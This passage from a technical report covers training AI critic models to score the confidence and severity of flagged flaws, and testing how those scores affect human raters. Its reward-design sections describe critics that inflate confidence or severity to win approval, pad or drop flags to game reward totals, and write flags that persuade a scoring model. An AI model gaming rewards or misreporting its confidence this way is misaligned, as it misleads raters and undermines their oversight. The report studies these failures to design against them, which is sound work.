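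Leng and colleagues tried something similar on models that answer questions. Their method, PPO-C, removes the stated confidence before the reward model scores an answer. It then raises the reward for high confidence if the answer scored above the recent average, and for low confidence if it scored below. Calibration improved compared with ordinary training, and accuracy stayed about the same or rose.

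The adjustment still doesn't reward honest probabilities. It increases linearly with stated confidence, so a model that expects its answer to score even slightly above average does best by claiming certainty. "Above average" also refers to the reward model's score, not to whether the answer is correct.

If raters can't see a critic's confidence score, it can't influence their approval, and the Brier score again rewards critics for honestly estimating the chance of approval. But raters may approve a flag that is convincing and wrong, so such flags would still get high confidence scores. Critics could also exaggerate in the flag's text instead of its label, for example by writing "catastrophic". To prevent this, raters would need to see a neutral version of the flag.

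### Rewarding the critic on adjudicated flags

A more thorough remedy is to have experts adjudicate a random sample of flags and train the confidence score only on those. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, showed how well this kind of reward can work for models that answer questions with known answers. Their method, RLCR, has the model state a confidence *q* with each answer. If *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

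*y* − (*q* − *y*)².

They proved that a model does best under this rule by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. They then trained a small model on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. The table compares RLCR with ordinary training on correctness alone, and with ordinary training plus a separate model that predicts confidence. It gives the expected calibration error (ECE) and the AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than chance:

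| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE on other tasks | AUROC on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, with a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR greatly improved both calibration and resolution, and accuracy hardly changed. Calibration was much worse on other tasks, so a company would still need to test the scores on its own work. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by also using the model's stated confidence in its reasoning. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that such training learns only from scores the model happens to produce. If a critic marks every flag 95%, training can't reward it for a 60%.

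RLCR's rule doesn't cover how many flags a critic should raise. An honestly scored flag with probability *p* earns *p*² on average. If training adds up the rewards across a critique, every extra flag raises the expected total, so the critic would learn to list even wild guesses. If training averages them, adding a flag with a 20% chance to one with a 90% chance lowers the expected reward from 0.81 to 0.425. The critic would then learn to leave out doubtful flags, including severe ones. Designers therefore need a separate reward for choosing which flags to raise.

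Adjudicating some flags and using approval for the rest doesn't fully remove the incentive to exaggerate confidence. Suppose a flag has a 50% chance of being real and the approval rate is 0.3 + 0.6*q*, as before. If experts adjudicate half of such flags and approval decides the others, the critic does best by stating 62.5% confidence. If they adjudicate a quarter, it does best by stating 100%. Leaving unadjudicated flags out of this part of the training is better.

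For severity, the company could reward the critic less the further its label is from the expert's rating, as Shao and colleagues did for proof scores. This penalizes understatement as much as overstatement. As in an audit, the experts must not see the critic's label.

The main obstacle is getting precise rewards, which *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) notes are harder to obtain for critiques than for answers. Inserting bugs is an easier way to get known outcomes, but it shows only whether the critic found those bugs. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) rewards a critic of mathematical proofs for reporting errors that experts also marked. Once the critic has found the first fatal error, the benchmark doesn't count later complaints as false, because the experts may not have listed them. Critics of chatbot answers would need similar rules for valid flags that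 the experts missed.

### Using a separate model to score flags

A company can also have a separate model, trained on adjudicated flags, score the critic's flags, so that the critic has no score to inflate. Damani and colleagues found that a separate confidence model was nearly as well calibrated as RLCR but worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, especially on unfamiliar tasks. They suggest that RLCR may generalize better partly because the same model answers and judges its confidence, so it can reuse its reasoning.

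A separate scorer may also miss what the critic noticed. McAleese and colleagues trained models to predict whether code contained an inserted bug. In the 10% of cases where the largest model was most confidently wrong, critics caught the bug about 54% of the time. These models judged code rather than flags, but a scorer that missed the same bugs could give low scores to the critic's most valuable flags.

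Scorers are much more accurate when they have a human critique to compare with. On 49 examples, Wang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly judged 73% of critiques on its own and 92% when it compared their main points with those of a human critique. For the cheaper GPT-5 mini, the figures were 49% and 86%. The sample is small, but the difference is large enough to favour paying for human critiques for at least some of the training data.

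Wang and colleagues rewarded the critic using a measure that counts the share of the human's points it mentioned but also penalizes extra points. Rewarding the share alone tended to make the critic exploit the reward, since a critic can raise that share just by making more points.

The protection is weaker if the scorer's verdict is part of the critic's reward, because the critic can then learn to write flags that convince the scorer. Wang and colleagues also found that a fixed scorer becomes less accurate as training changes the critic's writing, so they kept updating it on new critiques they could compare with human ones. A company that uses the scorer only to display confidence largely avoids these problems, but it would still need newly adjudicated flags whenever it retrained the critic.

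## Testing the display before use and monitoring it afterwards

No published experiment appears to have compared flags shown with scores to the same flags shown without them, so a company that wants to show scores should run its own trial first. It also has to monitor the display once it is in use, because the AI critic, the work being evaluated and the raters all change over time.

### Four versions of the same flags

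The trial randomly assigns each rater to one of four displays:

| | Without severity labels | With severity labels |
|---|---|---|
| Without confidence scores | Flags only | Flags and severity |
| With confidence scores | Flags and confidence | Flags, confidence and severity |

All four groups should see the same flags, worded the same way and in the same order. The interface in OpenAI's 2022 experiment sorted critiques by score, so a fair comparison group would have needed the sorted list too. Each rater should see only one display, because someone who has learned to distrust the scores in one display might carry that distrust into the next.

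Experts need to determine before the trial which flags are real. The flags should come from the critic, since false flags invented by a researcher may be easier to spot than the critic's own mistakes. The company should draw flags at random from each confidence level. If it picked 50 real and 50 false flags from those marked 80%, the trial would be testing a miscalibrated score, because only half of those flags would be real.

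Some of the items should have no flaws, to test whether spurious flags make raters mark down good work. Maddila, Rashik and colleagues (2026) describe a sensible source of clean items in *From Code Review to Code Critique*. Their benchmark at Meta has about 300 code changes, 30% of them clean. The clean ones are the final versions of changes that had drawn useful comments on an earlier version but none on the last, so they resemble the flawed ones. A lack of comments doesn't prove that code is flawless, though, so experts should still check these items.

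### What to measure

The main outcomes are the share of real flags that raters accept, the share of spurious flags they accept, the accuracy of their overall judgment and the time they take. Looking at spurious flags alone can be misleading, as this invented example with 60 real and 40 spurious flags shows:

| Display | Real flags accepted | Spurious flags accepted | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
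| Flags only | 48 (80%) | 16 (40%) | 28 |
| Flags and confidence | 42 (70%) | 12 (30%) | 30 |

The scores led raters to accept fewer spurious flags, but only by making them more sceptical of every flag. Raters made slightly more mistakes overall when they saw the scores. If missing a real flaw is worse than accepting a spurious one, the scores did more harm than the last column shows.

The company can test the overall judgment by comparing each rater's grade with one that experts agreed on. This comparison matters most for training, which uses the grade and not the decisions about individual flags. The measured rating time should include time spent checking flags, and the interface should record which flags raters checked. A display that leaves the total time unchanged could still be worthwhile if it leads raters to check doubtful, severe flags instead of trivial ones.

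### Shuffled scores

A fifth group should see confidence scores that the company has randomly reassigned among the flags. These raters see the same numbers equally often, but the numbers contain no information about which flags are real. Here are three possible results for the share of spurious flags accepted:

| Flags only | Correct scores | Shuffled scores | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
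| 40% | 30% | 30% | Any score makes raters more cautious |
| 40% | 30% | 40% | Raters use the information in the scores |
| 40% | 40% | 40% | Raters ignore the scores |

The shuffled group also shows how strongly a number influences raters. If raters accept 70% of the flags shown with a 90% confidence score and 30% of those shown with a 20% score, the scores must have caused the difference, because they were assigned at random. Shuffling severity labels in another group would show how much the word "critical" lowers the grade for the same flaw. The translation experiments could not separate these effects.

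Raters may notice that shuffled scores make no sense and start ignoring them, so the measured influence could be smaller than it would be with a credible critic. The company should tell these raters about the shuffling afterwards and keep their grades out of training.

### How many raters the trial needs

Suppose raters accept 40% of spurious flags without scores, and the company wants to detect a fall to 30%. The number of independent judgments it needs in each group is about

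*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two acceptance rates. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 from wanting 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For 40% and 30%, the result is 7.85 × 0.45 / 0.01, or about 353 judgments of spurious flags per group.

Judgments by the same rater are not independent, because some people accept almost everything and others very little. The *intra-rater correlation*, *ρ*, measures how similar one rater's judgments are. If each rater judges *m* spurious flags, the company has to multiply the sample by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With 20 flags per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95 and the total rises to about 690:

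| Spurious flags per rater | Correlation | Judgments per group | Raters per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05 | 690 | 35 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 1,220 | 25 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 1,690 | 85 |

Five groups of 35 would take 175 raters. Giving each rater more flags would reduce this number, but at a correlation of 0.05 the company would still need about 18 raters per group, even with unlimited flags. The true correlation could be much higher, since the translators in Riley and colleagues' experiment differed widely in how many planted errors they kept. A small pilot would give a better estimate.

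Flags differ too, since some spurious ones fool nearly everyone. If every rater judged the same 20 flags, the result might apply only to those flags, so it is better to draw each rater's flags from a shared pool of several hundred.

Testing the overall judgment may take a larger trial than testing the flags. If a rater's 20 spurious and 20 real flags come from ten items, that rater gives only ten grades. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 80% takes about 290 independent grades per group. If each rater gives ten grades, with a correlation of 0.05 between grades from the same rater, it takes about 420, which means 43 raters instead of 35.

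If the company compares three scored displays with plain flags, a standard correction to keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5% raises the 353 judgments to about 471. Testing whether confidence scores help more when severity labels are also present takes about twice as many judgments as detecting an effect of the same size in a simple comparison. Detecting a fall from 40% to 35% takes about 1,470 judgments, so a trial designed to detect a 10-point fall could easily miss a useful improvement.

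### Monitoring the display in use

Once the display is in use, the company should track how often raters accept flags at each confidence level. If they accept flags marked 30% as often as those marked 90%, they are ignoring the scores. If they accept nearly every flag marked 90% within a few seconds, they may have stopped checking those flags.

However, raters' acceptance of a flag can't show whether its score is right, because a high score can lead raters to accept the flag, as it can during training. Experts therefore have to check a random sample of flags, as in the original calibration test, without seeing the raters' decisions. The sample should include flags that raters rejected.

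The company needs to run this calibration check whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the kind of work. With 100 adjudicated flags scored at 80% confidence, the observed share of correct flags is accurate to within about 8 percentage points, which is enough to catch a serious failure but not a small drift.

Tracking the share of flags at the top severity level can reveal severity inflation earlier. In the benchmark described in *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), the two most serious of six levels, "Blocker" and "Critical", account for about 3% of the defects. A critic that labeled a quarter of its flags on similar code as critical would need investigating. Experts' ratings of the company's own work are a better baseline, since dangerous flaws are more common in some kinds of work.

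Suppose the critic normally labels 5% of 1,000 weekly flags critical. Chance alone would usually keep the share between about 3.6% and 6.4%, so a jump to 10% is a real change. Riskier work could still explain it, which the company can test by running the previous version of the critic on the same items. To prevent inflation, the severity guide in *PROBE* (2026), a study of bugs found by coding agents, asks for the lower level when two adjacent ones seem equally suitable. The guide explains that a later check can easily raise a label, but spotting an inflated one may require rereading the code from scratch.

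The number of flags per item also matters. *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that the more comments a review bot posted on a code change, the less relevant they were on average. A minority of items can cause most of a rise in the average number of flags. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found that three of four AI tools posted 58–65% more comments per change when reviewing code written by the same product, but most of the difference came from a minority of changes with very many comments.

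### Secretly seeded flags

A company can also test its raters by adding flags with known answers to their ordinary work. A false flag shown with 90% confidence tests whether raters trust the score too much. The test should include real flags too, or a rater who rejects everything would get a perfect result.

Estimating one rater's acceptance rate this way takes time. Suppose one flag in 50 is a seeded spurious flag and a rater judges 200 flags a day. The rater will see 20 seeded flags in a five-day week. If the rater accepts six of them, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%. After eight weeks with the same proportion accepted, the range would narrow to about 23% to 38%. Weekly figures are therefore more useful for judging a whole team than a single rater.

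Seeded flags should be rare because they make the scores less accurate. If 90 of 100 flags marked with 90% confidence are real and the company adds five spurious ones with the same score, the share that are real falls to 86%. The company should tell raters that it sometimes seeds flags, without revealing which ones, and have someone regrade the affected items before using them for training.

### What the logs of AI code reviewers show

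Code review provides the largest public record of how people respond to AI-flagged flaws. Three studies measured these responses differently:

- Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, used language models to judge whether developers' later changes did what a comment asked.
- Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, classified developers' replies to comments from CodeRabbit.
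- Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, counted how often someone marked a comment's discussion thread as resolved.

| Study | AI comments counted | Measure of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 4,486 from four tools | Later code addressed the comment | 0.9–19.2%, depending on the tool |
| Lin and colleagues | 31,073 from CodeRabbit that drew a reply | Developer accepted the suggestion | 36.4% |
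| Cynthia and colleagues | 54,713 from Copilot, Cursor and Codex | Someone marked the thread resolved | 54.8–72.9%, depending on the tool |

The studies cover different tools, projects and periods, so the measure isn't the only reason for the wide range. But each measure has its own bias. In the first study, developers addressed 60% of human comments, a much higher share than for AI comments. About 40% of the most widely used tool's comments contained no specific suggestion, so developers had nothing definite to address. Even when the code changed as suggested, the developer might have made that change anyway.

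The CodeRabbit study excluded more than 90% of the tool's comments because nobody replied to them. Developers who agree with a comment may just fix the code, so the replies could overrepresent disagreement. Developers rejected 56.3% of the comments in the sample, but only 43.3% of the rejected comments were false positives, or about a quarter of all the comments studied. One false positive, labeled "Critical", was a warning about an infinite loop that the server already prevented. In 42% of the rejections, the suggestion was valid but conflicted with a deliberate choice or a personal preference. For example, one developer declined to add error handling to a prototype.

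Unresolved threads are also weak evidence that a flag was wrong. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 unresolved discussions in which a developer had replied. In 114 of them, the developer had accepted the comment but hadn't marked the thread as resolved.

The opposite error, treating a flaw as fixed when it is still present, is more dangerous. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, gives the example of a function that should reject zero and negative quantities but doesn't. Reformatting the code can make a review comment about the flaw look outdated without fixing anything. A later change might reject negative numbers but still accept zero, and another might fix the flaw completely before a further edit brings it back. In artificial code histories, a rule that counted a comment as resolved once the lines it referred to had changed did so in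 72.9% of the cases where the flaw was still present. The histories were built to contain such problems, so this figure doesn't measure how common they are in practice.

A company can choose a measure that suits its purpose, but should name that measure precisely. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) lists studies that judge usefulness by code changes, closing times, developers' responses or whether reviewers passed a comment on to the author, none of which is the same as adjudicated validity.

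### What developers complain about

Surveys can reveal problems that logs miss. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August 2026. These are the shares of respondents who met each problem with AI review at least half the time:

| Problem | Share of respondents |
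|---|---|
| AI comments missed important issues | 54% |
| Comments were too wordy or complex | 53% |
| They worried that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI | 46% |
| Comments were nitpicks | 42% |
| Comments were inaccurate | 35% |
| Comments were hard or slow to verify | 28% |

The most common complaint was about flaws that the AI never flagged. These won't appear in a log of responses to flags, so the company would need experts to review a sample of complete items to find them. Over-reliance was another worry, and the only main kind of problem for which the developers offered no helpful strategy. Still, 89% of them said they had checked whether AI comments were valid or relevant, and only 4% said they mostly ignored them.

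Raters' opinions of a tool can't replace measured outcomes. In the same survey, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made them faster, but developers who used AI for review did not find it easier to keep up with their workload.

### Whether the label caused the response

These field studies provide little evidence about how stated severity or confidence affects developers. Cynthia and colleagues tested which features of a comment predicted whether developers would act on it, but stated severity and confidence were not among them. The strongest predictor was a ready-made code suggestion, which raised the odds by about 60%, while developers were slightly less likely to act on longer comments. Together, the features predicted developers' responses only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.58.

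A company could find that engineers fix 80% of flags labeled critical and 50% of those labeled minor even if the labels had no effect. Suppose engineers fix 90% of serious flaws and 40% of trivial ones, whatever the label. If 80% of the "critical" flags and 20% of the "minor" ones describe serious flaws, engineers will fix 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80% of the first group and 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40% = 50% of the second.

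Confidence scores have the same problem, because flags with higher scores should be real more often, and developers can often tell whether a flag is real by reading the code. Labels may also be correlated with other features, such as a longer explanation or a ready-made fix. Causation can also run in reverse. In Newman and colleagues' survey, developers who used AI for review had slightly more trouble keeping up, probably because heavy workloads had led them to adopt it.

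When the interface shows bands, the company can get a partial answer from its logs. If "high" begins at 80%, for example, flags scored 79% and 81% should be almost equally likely to be real, so a sudden jump in acceptance at 80% would suggest that the word "high" influences raters.

The company can get a clearer answer by hiding the labels on a random tenth of items and comparing how raters treat flags the critic rated critical with and without the label. It should hide the labels for whole items, because if only one flag in a list lacked a label, raters might assume the critic had rated it unimportant.
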